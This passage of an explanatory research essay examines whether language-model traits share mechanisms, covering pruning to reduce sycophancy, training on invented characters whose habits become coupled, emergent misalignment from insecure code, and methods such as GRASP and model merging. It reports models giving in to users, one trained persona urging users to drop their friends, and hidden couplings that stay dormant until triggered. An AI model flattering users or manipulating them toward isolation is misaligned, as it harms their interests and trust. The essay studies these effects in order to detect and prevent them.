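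On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% of the time, down from 51.3%. The rate also fell for kinds of pressure that were not used to choose the weights. When the user argued for the wrong answer, for example, Llama gave in 55.4% of the time, down from 89.7%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect.

The models also updated less on claims from reliable sources. The next table shows how far a claim shifted the models' log-odds towards the claimed answer.

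| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User gives the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Deleting weights chosen for their role in sycophancy reduced Llama's response to a user's wrong answer by 35% and its response to a reliable correction by 53%. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. The deletion therefore weakened Llama's useful habit of responding to reliable corrections proportionally more than it weakened sycophancy.

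General ability held up fairly well after pruning. Neither model lost more than four percentage points on any of 12 tests of reading, knowledge, coding and learning from examples. Two of the tests used arbitrary labels that the model had to work out from examples in the prompt. Pruning hardly affected Llama's scores on these two tests and slightly raised Qwen's, so the models could evidently still use their context for other purposes.

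### Why this is better evidence than a correlation

Shapira and colleagues chose the weights without using any examples of reliable sources, so they could not have selected them for their effect on the second habit. Deleting those weights still weakened it. A difference in confidence between models can't explain this, because they compared a model with a pruned copy of itself. The random deletions and general tests also make broad damage an unlikely explanation.

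They then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, to see whether it would find the same weights. The table gives the share of the 1,000 weights that two selections had in common.

| Selections compared | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, repeated with new examples | 69.9% | 84.7% |
| Sycophancy and reliable sources | 30.2% | 38.8% |
| Sycophancy and recalling facts | 0.7% | 1.0% |

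Even two selections of weights for the same trait overlap only partly, so the overlap between such repeated selections is the standard for complete sharing. The overlap between sycophancy and warranted updating is a little under half of that. This result is easier to interpret than the Fisher-information overlap between BERT shortcuts, because the pruning score accounts for whether a weight promotes or opposes the behaviour, and because deleting the weights confirmed that they matter.

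The test still does not show what the shared weights do. The prompts for the two habits are nearly identical except for who makes the claim. A weight that helps the model detect which answer someone has endorsed would therefore be necessary for both habits, even if other weights determined whom the model trusts. The fact-recall selection and the tests of general ability would not rule this out, because none of them includes an endorsed answer.

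The result also does not show that the two habits are inseparable. More than half of the weights in each selection were absent from the other. One could test this by adding examples of warranted updating to the preservation set, choosing the weights again and checking whether sycophancy still falls. Shapira and colleagues suspect that separating the habits will take targeted training, which they leave to future work.

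Pruning did not consistently reduce overpraising a user's work or excessively validating a user's views, two other behaviours that people call sycophancy. These behaviours may have different mechanisms, although the tests were rough. In Llama, random deletion raised the score for overly positive feedback from 49.4 to 54.5, a bigger change than targeted pruning made.

### What each test can detect

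Merging, single-trait training and pruning have different weaknesses, so a coupling that shows up in all three is more likely to come from a shared mechanism.

| Test | Source of the differences | Evidence for a shared mechanism | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Parents with different training | The traits keep the same ratio in merges of varied parents | Parents whose training data always paired the traits |
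| Training one trait | New examples or rewards | The second trait moves however the first is raised | Data that contains both traits, or drift |
| Pruning | Deleted weights | The second trait weakens while general ability holds | A general step that both traits need |

Merging misses any mechanism that every parent inherited from pre-training, because the mechanism cancels out when the task vectors are computed. Pruning could still find it, because pruning deletes whole weights, not just the changes from fine-tuning. Training on a single trait can also reveal an existing mechanism, but only if the training changes or activates it. Unlike merging, this method doesn't depend on which parents are available.

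Negative results are hard to interpret in all three tests. Changing one trait alone by weight arithmetic does not prove that the traits have separate mechanisms. In a training experiment, the second trait may already be too close to the end of its scale to move further. After pruning, the remaining weights may compensate for the deleted ones. The scoring method also estimates each weight's effect separately, so it can miss weights that matter only in combination.

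Merging needs only compatible models and a way to score them, whereas pruning by this method requires access to a model's weights and gradients. Shapira and colleagues could therefore measure Opus 5's behaviour but could not delete weights from it. Their evidence that sycophancy and warranted updating share weights comes entirely from models with seven or eight billion parameters.

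## Can co-occurrence in training data become a shared mechanism?

Co-occurrence in training data can at least create a working link between two traits, and probably a shared mechanism. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents about an invented character with two unrelated habits. When they later trained the models to show one habit, the other appeared too. A shared training history and a shared mechanism can therefore both explain why two traits go together, because the history can create the mechanism. If that happens before the parent models diverge, merging them won't reveal it.

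### Invented characters with two habits

The team made up three characters:

- Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.
- Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing in order to conquer humanity.
- Ducky explains science in the manner of a friendly rubber duck, and persuades people to give up their human friends and rely on it alone.

For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents describing both habits, in formats such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict the text, as in pre-training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one habit. For Ducky, these were duck-like explanations of science, unrelated to friendship.

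The untrained habit appeared in 0% of answers after training on the documents alone or fine-tuning alone, but in 23% to 93% after both, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model fine-tuned only to explain science like a duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Two other judge models rated the same answers, and the range was almost the same, 25% to 93%.

The coupling also depended on which habit the team trained. They fine-tuned Qwen on similar habits that the documents had not described, such as loving cats, being interested in chemistry or explaining science like Mickey Mouse. The model learned each of these perfectly, but the untrained habit appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the habit in the documents. The Acaciawl documents partly taught this selectivity, because the instructions for writing them included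 the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. The instructions for Ducky and Quanquer had no such rule, so those results are better evidence.

Couplings can also form a chain. The team added 1,000 documents about a new character who shared one of Ducky's habits, hostility to friendship, and recommended whisky as a birthday present for classmates. No document described both the duck style and the whisky, and the new documents never used Ducky's name. Yet after fine-tuning on the duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of answers. The equivalent figures were 71% for Quanquer and 100% for Acaciawl.

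In the reverse direction, training on the love of acacias brought out the love of owls in 100% of answers, and training on world conquest brought out the interest in quantum mechanics in 97%. But training on hostility to friendship never brought out the duck style.

### Prompts, steering and unlearning

Like fine-tuning, a system prompt that asks for the other habit brings out the untrained one. So does activation steering, which adds a direction associated with a habit to the model's activations while it writes. The table shows how often the untrained habit appeared in models trained on the documents.

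| What the team did next | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the other habit in a system prompt | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Steered towards the other habit | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Steered, after removing any overlap between the two habits' directions | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Unlearned the untrained habit, then fine-tuned on the other | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the documents, neither prompting nor steering produced the untrained habit. The steering figures probably overstate the effect, because each is the best result from many settings, with only ten answers per setting. The wording of the prompt also mattered. For Quanquer, one phrasing produced talk of conquest in 62% of answers and another in 21%.

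For the unlearning test, the team made the model less likely to give 1,000 answers that showed the untrained habit. Later fine-tuning still taught the other habit, which appeared in 98% to 100% of answers. It is unclear whether unlearning removed the link between the habits or only suppressed the untrained one. Either way, a developer has to know which habit to unlearn, and a model with a hidden coupling behaves normally until something triggers it.

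### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation, which others had proposed in various forms, for why learning about a character would change how the model itself behaves. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate many kinds of character, because it is easier to predict what someone will write with some idea of who they are. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents.

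On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. In the language of probability,

P(character | answers) ∝ P(answers | character) × P(character)

P(untrained habit) = Σ over characters of P(untrained habit | character) × P(character | answers)

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the documents have left Ducky with a probability of 0.001 and the ordinary Assistant with 0.999. Ducky would give a duck-like answer 90% of the time, and the ordinary Assistant 1% of the time. One duck-like answer then raises Ducky's probability to 8%, two raise it to 89% and three to 99.9%. Ducky's hostility to friendship comes along, although no training answer showed it. A model that never read the documents has no such character to select. Explaining science like a schoolteacher is no evidence for Ducky, which fits the selectivity results. (A network doesn't literally carry out this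 calculation. The claim is that training has a similar effect.)

### How good is the evidence for it?

Some of the best evidence comes from changing what an example implies without changing the behaviour it trains. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code no longer makes it broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for that code. Developers call adding such a request inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code suggests malice when it is unasked for, but obedience when the user requests it. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model wrote in German when told to respond as Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

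Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits form early in pre-training and can still steer the finished chat model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual persona features, which produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and could also suppress misalignment. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that later training only loosely ties a model to its usual persona, which may be why a thousand short answers can dislodge it.

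But the same study by Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. A model evidently doesn't take on every character it reads about. This fits Hahm and colleagues' result of 0% after training on the documents alone.

Nadaf contrasts the persona account with a simpler one, in which the weight changes that serve a narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. His evidence is mixed. The first step of fine-tuning on insecure code did push the model towards misaligned answers more than the first step on the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. The persona account predicts a clear difference between the two versions, but by the end of training judges found no more misalignment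 with the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%) than with the educational one (4.5% to 8.0%).

The account is also hard to refute. Ducky's hostility to friendship did not bring out the duck style, which seems to count against the idea that fine-tuning selects a whole character. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the training answers, written in an ordinary voice, taught the model not to sound like a duck. A supporter could say that those answers were evidence against Ducky. That may be right, but no one predicted it. Marks and colleagues similarly attribute some odd behaviour, such as models complying with harmful requests after a string of nonsense, to flaws in how the model portrays the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete their account is. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of emergent misalignment have focused too narrowly on manipulating internal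 representations that researchers define subjectively.

The results of the Ducky experiments may not require a persona to explain them. The model could have learned a general rule, such as "whoever loves owls loves acacias", and applied it to itself. The documents used to extend Acaciawl's chain state such a rule directly, with no named character. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to write documents in which the two habits occur together but belong to different people. If the coupling still formed, a persona could not be the reason.

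### A functional link with a historical origin

Linkage disequilibrium leaves the loci functionally separate. Altering a gene to make a plant taller would not darken its flowers, even in a population where tall plants usually have dark ones. In the experiments with invented characters, however, strengthening one habit did bring out the other, because training had turned an association in the documents into a link in how the model works.

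Steering suggests that the traits share a mechanism. Intervening on activations associated with owls also produced a love of acacias, even after the team had removed the part of the owl direction that pointed towards acacias. But nobody has located the components. A single representation of Ducky might drive both habits, or the duck style might trigger the hostility to friendship through a one-way connection. The pruning test that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy could help distinguish these possibilities.

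The nearest biological case is probably a supergene, a group of neighbouring genes that organisms inherit as a unit because something, often an inverted stretch of chromosome, prevents recombination between them. In primroses, a supergene controls the length of the style (the stalk leading to the ovary) and the height of the anthers. Some plants have long styles and low anthers, and others have short styles and high anthers. As in the models, traits that occurred together in the past now have a lasting link.

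A supergene, though, changes how genes are inherited, not what each one does, so disabling the gene for style length need not move the anthers. The documents about Ducky, by contrast, left the model's weights as separable as before but changed what happens to one habit when training strengthens the other. A supergene resists recombination because its genes are inherited together, whereas a learned coupling would resist merging because all the parents may have it.

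### What merging would miss

The rest of this argument is inference, not an experimental result. Suppose that training on the Ducky documents changes a model's weights by d. Two developers then fine-tune copies of that model for their own purposes, adding changes τ₁ and τ₂. The average of their models is

θ_start + d + (τ₁ + τ₂)/2

So d stays at full strength, like a shortcut that both BERT models had learned. Task vectors measured from the developers' common starting point don't contain d, so adding or subtracting them can't remove it directly. Gilestro gives a similar rule for averages of models' outputs, in which an item's expected share in the child is its share in a parent that holds it, multiplied by the chance that a parent holds it. That chance is 1 here.

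This is the same limitation that the breeding test has with variants that every plant carries. The two habits would be coupled only because all the parent models share 1,000 documents in their training history. An experimenter who merged many descendants of the model would find that the coupling survived every merge, and might wrongly conclude that the habits depend on each other by nature.

To learn more, the experimenter would need a parent that had never trained on the documents. Averaging it with a model that had would give

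θ_start + d/2 + (τ₁ + τ₂)/2

Now d is at half strength. The document-free parent should first be trained on the same amount of ordinary web text, so that the two parents differ only in the documents about Ducky. The merged model might show neither habit, as the original did after training on the documents alone. Testing for the coupling would therefore require fine-tuning the merged model on duck-like science answers and checking whether its answers turn against friendship. Halving d without a second parent would be a useful control, because the coupling might appear only above some threshold strength of d.

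No one seems to have published such an experiment. In an equally interesting variation, one parent would learn from the documents that link the duck style to hostility towards friendship, and the other from those that link that hostility to whisky. If fine-tuning the average of the two parents on the duck style made it recommend whisky, merging would have created a coupling that neither parent had.

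A parent model without the association is easy to make when the association comes from invented documents, because they can be left out of its training. It's much harder when the association comes from pre-training, as it would if warm people in books and online also tended to flatter. Every model fine-tuned from the same base would then have the association. A parent without it would have to be pre-trained separately on different text, and independently trained models are the hardest to merge. Branching from an early checkpoint might be a compromise, but the result on persona directions suggests that some associations form too early for that.

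### Blocking the association during training

If merging can't remove a coupling that all the parent models share, it makes sense to prevent the coupling from forming. Inoculation prompting tries to do this by changing what the training examples imply, but it may hide the problem instead. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which inoculated models passed general tests but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled their training data.

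Training only some of the layers can limit how far a behaviour spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one topic and measured unsafe advice about others. They found an approximately straight-line relation,

Φ⁻¹(rate on another topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A smaller slope β means that unsafe advice on the other topic rises less as the model learns the training topic. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the team trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter or penalising large weights made little difference. The method did not work for sycophancy, which spread to other topics almost completely whichever layers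 they trained.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, block a direction of change instead of a layer. Their method, GRASP, relies on the unwanted trait being more uniform than the task. Suppose that 1,000 examples of insecure code cover 20 kinds of flaw, all written with the same malicious attitude. The attitude pushes the weights in one direction 1,000 times, while each kind of flaw pushes in its own direction only 50 times. The strongest direction in the resulting weight changes should therefore belong to the attitude. GRASP uses this in three steps:

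1. Fine-tune a LoRA adapter in the usual way.
2. In each table of weight changes, find the strongest direction, uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers of length 1.
3. Discard the adapter and train a new one, removing that direction from every gradient g.

The third step replaces g with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ × uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ is the size of the gradient's component along uvᵀ. The new adapter can hardly change the weights in that direction, but whatever the pre-trained model already had there stays. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the direction they find overlaps with the true one by at least

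1 − 2m / (s × √r) − a noise term that shrinks with more data

Here s is the strength of the unwanted trait's average push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions the task spreads over. If s is five times m and r is 25, the overlap is at least 0.92 before accounting for noise.

| Fine-tuning data | What the team measured | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
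| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 59.1% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers, ignoring incoherent ones | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Success at the trained task | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Bad medical advice | Adherence to the trained style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |
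| Right-leaning financial advice | Substance of financial advice (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The drop from 59.1% is less impressive than it looks, since most of those answers seem to have been incoherent. On politics, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before any fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift caused by fine-tuning. The medical result is the most informative about coupling. Broad misalignment fell by about three quarters while the model kept the bad medical style it had learned. This agrees with what Orgad and colleagues found when they deleted weights before harmful fine-tuning.

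Nadaf tried a similar projection, but misalignment was 26.6% with it and 26.7% without. He took his directions from a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning, while GRASP takes them from the weight changes that the fine-tuning makes. When he instead blocked directions derived from the weight changes of misaligned models, misaligned answers became less probable by one measure, but the judged rate of misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also became much worse at portraying a bad character on request. The choice of direction matters, though it may not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

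Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test GRASP on couplings formed by documents, and there are reasons to doubt it would work on them. The method assumes that the unwanted trait is present in the fine-tuning data and poorly predicted by the model. The answers that brought out Ducky's hostility to friendship contained no hostility, and the documents had already trained the model to predict the two habits together. All the answers shared the duck style, so the strongest direction might well be that style, and blocking it would keep the model from learning the one habit the developer wanted.

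## What could count as a gene locus in a neural network?

No part of a neural network has all the properties of a gene locus. An adapter trained for a single trait comes closest, because a developer can add it to a model or leave it out, but it may contain several mechanisms that are always transferred together. Single weights are easy to shuffle but rarely have an effect on their own.

The breeding test relies on three properties of a locus. Offspring can inherit it separately from other loci. It has a matching position in both parents, so reshuffling doesn't produce offspring with too many copies of one gene and none of another. And researchers can attribute effects to its variants. The table shows how well different parts of a network meet these conditions when both parents come from one base model.

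| Candidate | Separately inherited? | Matching position? | Effect of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Neuron | Yes, if all its weights move together | Mostly | Sometimes, but usually on several things |
| Layer | Yes | Yes | Partly, for some broad skills |
| Direction in activations | No | Roughly | Often |
| Direction in weights | Yes, by adding or subtracting it | Yes | Yes, often with side effects |
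| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes, but perhaps from several mechanisms |

Directions in activations fail the test of inheritance because a merge combines only weights. Activations arise later, when the merged model runs.

### Three features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues note in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that single neurons in large language models rarely correspond to one clean feature. Representations are usually distributed, meaning each feature involves many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features.

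Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. This works if the features are rarely present together. The team trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

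Three features are enough to show what this means for inheritance. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

feature 1 = (1, 0)

feature 2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

feature 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only feature 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network reads 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both present, it reads only 0.5 for each. If all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and it reads 0 for each.

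Now suppose that the first activation passes through a weight w₁ before the network reads it, and the second through a weight w₂. Both weights start at 1. When one feature is present on its own, its reading is

feature 1: w₁

feature 2 or 3: 0.25 × w₁ + 0.75 × w₂

Changing w₁ affects all three features, and changing w₂ affects two. Setting w₂ to zero would make features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. To halve feature 1 without changing the others, training would have to change both weights, w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to about 1.17. Suppose fine-tuning did this in parent A, while parent B kept the original weights.

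| Model | w₁ | w₂ | Feature 1 | Features 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Parent B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crossover, w₁ from A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Crossover, w₂ from A | 1 | 1.17 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.75 | 1 |

Both crossover children have altered readings for features 2 and 3, although the parents had the same readings for those features. Averaging leaves these readings at 1 because it keeps the two changes in proportion. This is a problem for anyone who wants to breed models, because the unit with a clean effect here is a direction in weight space. Crossover breaks up that direction when it shuffles the weights. Averaging preserves the direction but can't shuffle it.

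Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so features can be much closer to perpendicular and each weight's side effects can be smaller. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results from their toy models apply to real networks. Some weights in real models matter far more than others, but the ones Shapira and colleagues deleted to reduce sycophancy also supported a useful behavior.

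### When the neurons are in a different order

Copying whole neurons, with all their incoming and outgoing weights, would avoid splitting a neuron's function between parents. But independently trained networks may have the same neurons in a different order. Researchers who breed neural networks with evolutionary algorithms call this the competing-conventions problem.

Uriot and Izzo (2020), in *Safe Crossover of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment*, illustrate it with two networks of three hidden neurons. Both have learned features A, B and C, but in a different order:

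| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | A | B | C |
| Parent 2 | C | A | B |

If a child takes each neuron from the same position in one parent or the other, there are eight possible children. Two are copies of the parents, and each of the other six has one feature twice and lacks another (for example, A, A, B). Every mixture is therefore damaged, even though both parents compute the same function.

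Uriot and Izzo matched the neurons of two parent networks before combining the networks. They ran the same images through both parents, recorded each neuron's activations and paired neurons that responded alike. They compare this to cell division, in which matching chromosomes line up before exchanging segments. Their "crossover" linearly interpolated the parents' weights instead of exchanging them, so the experiment tests only whether matching helps averaging.

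Uriot and Izzo trained 400 networks from different random starts on each of two image sets and formed 200 pairs per set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the parents classified about 40% of images correctly. A plain average of their weights scored 10%, no better than guessing, and an average after matching neurons scored 25%. Matching worked much better on handwritten digits, where one version found a path of very low error between the parents. Even there, an average of only 203 of the 512 neurons had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7. Uriot and Izzo point out that one network may learn features that the other lacks and that many neurons only capture noise, so these neurons have no proper counterpart to swap with.

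Later matching methods did better. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the neurons of independently trained image networks and connected some of the networks with no loss barrier. They also gave a counterexample showing that reordering is not always enough.

A breeding experiment needs positions that match across a whole population, which is harder than matching two parents. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, shows that separately matching model A to B, B to C and C back to A does not return A's neurons to their original places. Which neurons count as "the same" therefore depends on which models the matching passes through. He instead matches every model to one shared ordering of neurons, which guarantees that the matches are consistent.

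*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* explains that, besides reordering the dimensions of a weight matrix in an attention layer, one can mix them in any reversible way without changing the layer's output, as long as another matrix undoes the mixing. Individual dimensions in two independently trained models may therefore have no counterparts, even though mixtures of them correspond.

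### What a common starting model fixes

Gene variants match because they descend from the same stretch of ancestral DNA. NEAT, an algorithm that evolves both the weights and the structure of small networks, imitates this. It gives each gene an "innovation number" and uses the numbers to pair genes with the same historical origin during crossover (Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen, 2023, *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search*).

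Models fine-tuned from the same base already have such labels, because each of their weights started as the weight at the same position in the base. According to Crisostomi, the neuron order fixed by pre-training only partly explains why fine-tuned models are easier to connect than independently trained ones.

However, the labels don't show where fine-tuning puts a new trait. Two training runs from the same base model could produce sycophancy through different neurons, much as two species can evolve similar wings through different genes. The BERT models that fell into separate basins used different mechanisms even though every position matched.

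LoRA adapters also have a small competing-conventions problem, because doubling every number in one of an adapter's two small tables and halving every number in the other leaves their product unchanged. *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write* (2026) warns that methods which link adapters through these tables can pick up such arbitrary choices instead of real relations between skills. A child with one table from each parent would generally be useless, which is another reason to combine the products instead of the tables.

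### Height is spread over thousands of loci too

Spreading a trait over thousands of weights doesn't rule out loci, since many traits of organisms are just as widely spread. Geneticists can still study human height, even though it is the most extreme case reported so far, according to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities*. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) found 12,111 independent variants associated with height in a study of 5.4 million people.

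The analogy can still hold when a trait is spread across many weights, as long as the pieces can be inherited independently and each has roughly the same effect when combined with different pieces. A genetic association study can find a variant among millions of people only if the variant has some average effect across their different genomes.

Some evidence suggests that weight changes can behave like this. Abilities usually survive when DARE deletes weight changes at random, as we would expect if each change made a small and roughly additive contribution. But this is evidence only about the ability that the changes were trained to produce. In the example with three features, the side effects appeared outside the trained ability, when a weight change was included without the other change that had compensated for it.

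Genetic variants and fine-tuned weight changes also have different histories. Human variants that affect height have gone through many rounds of recombination, so a tall person carries only some of the variants for tallness. A fine-tuned model gets all its weight changes for a trait together, and separating them when there are many takes many rounds of crossover, as the earlier calculation showed.

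### Skills in different layers

Larger blocks would need less shuffling if the boundaries between them fall between traits. Bandarkar and Peng (2025) report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* that the weights most important for mathematics and those most important for handling many languages are "distinctly non-overlapping". Earlier work had placed language ability mainly in the first and last layers and mathematical reasoning in the middle ones.

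Bandarkar and Peng checked this by training only some of the layers. The table shows average scores on English mathematics problems for four language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, after training on mathematics in English.

| Layers trained | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| All | 80.1% |
| All except the first eight and last four | 79.8% |
| Only the first eight and last four | 78.2% |

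Mathematics training works about as well without the outer layers but fails without the middle ones, which account for nearly all of the improvement. The total improvement is under two points, however. The experiment compared a few hand-chosen blocks, so it doesn't show that the important weights are individually separate.

A merging method called layer-swapping performs crossover with large blocks of layers. It takes the first and last layers from a model trained on a target language and the middle layers from a model trained on English mathematics. On mathematics problems in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, the swapped models averaged 21.5%, compared with 20.3% for the language parents, 19.6% for the mathematics parents and 19.0% for the starting models. Models trained on both datasets at once averaged 20.4%.

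The child outperformed both parents, so the blocks evidently carried something useful from each. The advantage over joint training is small, and Bandarkar and Peng generally reported the best of three ways to divide the weights, which favours the swapped models a little. (Training all the layers and then discarding some also worked better than freezing the unwanted layers from the start, so a layer's useful changes may depend on its neighbours during training even if they survive a move afterwards.)

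Behavioural traits may not divide neatly by layer. Sycophancy spread to new topics regardless of which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. Layer-swapping would be a good test for warmth and sycophancy only if someone first found layers that matter for one but not the other.

### Splitting a network into components

Researchers can look for the boundaries between loci instead of guessing them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting a network's weights into components that correspond to its mechanisms. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three requirements: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should use as few of them as possible to process each input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

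Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version of the method to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Each piece is the product of two lists of numbers, so a table of weights becomes

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The method can separate features in superposition because it can use more pieces than the table has rows or columns. In the three-feature example, the weights w₁ and w₂ form a table equal to two-thirds of the sum of three pieces, one for each feature.

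The team also required that the pieces not used for a given input could be weakened or removed in any combination without changing the output. During training, they used an adversarial search to look for the most damaging combinations. This requirement resembles the separability of loci, but it covers only the unused pieces. The pieces in use may still depend on each other.

The result was about 10,000 active pieces, and the model used an average of 205 for each token. Many had an interpretable role. Pieces in attention layers typically spanned several heads, so copying whole heads would have split them. The team could also change how the model predicts emotions by editing pieces by hand.

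The decomposition is still far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that each token needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about the loss the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search made the outputs diverge greatly. Even perfect pieces can overlap. Removing the piece for feature 1 from the small example lowers that feature's reading to 0.33, but also lowers the readings for the other two features to 0.83.

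Each of these pieces comes closer to having its own effect than a single weight or neuron does. The team decomposed only one language model, so it is still unknown whether the pieces of two fine-tuned models would match well enough to swap.

### One adapter per trait

Developers can also create separable units by training one LoRA adapter for each trait on the same base model. With ten adapters, including or omitting each one gives 1,024 different models without further training. Unlike averaging, this shuffles the units, because each model receives each adapter either whole or not at all.

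Suppose that adapter i raises warmth by aᵢ and sycophancy by bᵢ, that the effects add up, and that a coin flip decides whether each model receives it. Across the resulting models,

covariance of warmth and sycophancy = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / 4

Shuffling the adapters removes the associations between them in a single step, as in do O and Whitlock's computer shuffling of variants. After that, only adapters that affect both traits contribute to their covariance. If one adapter raises only warmth and another only sycophancy, the covariance is zero.

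The assumption that effects are additive often fails. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) finds that merged adapters conflict in a model's final layers. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four adapters at full strength reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3%. Halving their strength restored it to 70.5%. When the researchers searched for the adapter coefficients that worked best on a set of mathematics questions, the mathematics adapter got −0.5. An adapter's effect when merged with others can therefore be quite different from the one it was trained to have.

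*LoRA on the Go* (2025) reports that interference was not a dominant effect when the system chose and weighted adapters separately for each input. But a system that recombines its parts for each input is not like a single offspring with a fixed inheritance. The same is true of a system that uses experts, which are separate sub-networks that a router selects according to the input.

A deeper problem is that a single adapter can change both traits. If the warmth adapter also raises sycophancy, shuffling whole adapters can't show whether the cause is a shared mechanism or training examples that were both warm and flattering.

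Training traits separately also removes whatever they would have developed together. The activation oracles gained a skill from joint training that no merge of separate adapters reproduced. *Position* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for a similar loss in reasoning. Suppose one adapter has learned who Mona's teacher is and another has learned where that teacher was born. To say where Mona's teacher was born, a model with both adapters has to identify the teacher first and then use that answer to find the birthplace. According to the paper, adding or linearly merging the adapters only produces a weighted mixture of their separate answers.

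The new adapters may not be relevant to someone investigating an existing model. A chat model that became warm and sycophantic in one training run may use mechanisms that neither single-trait adapter contains. Splitting the weight changes from that run into components and shuffling them would be more informative, but this would require a decomposition method that works on much larger models than the one Bushnaq and colleagues studied.
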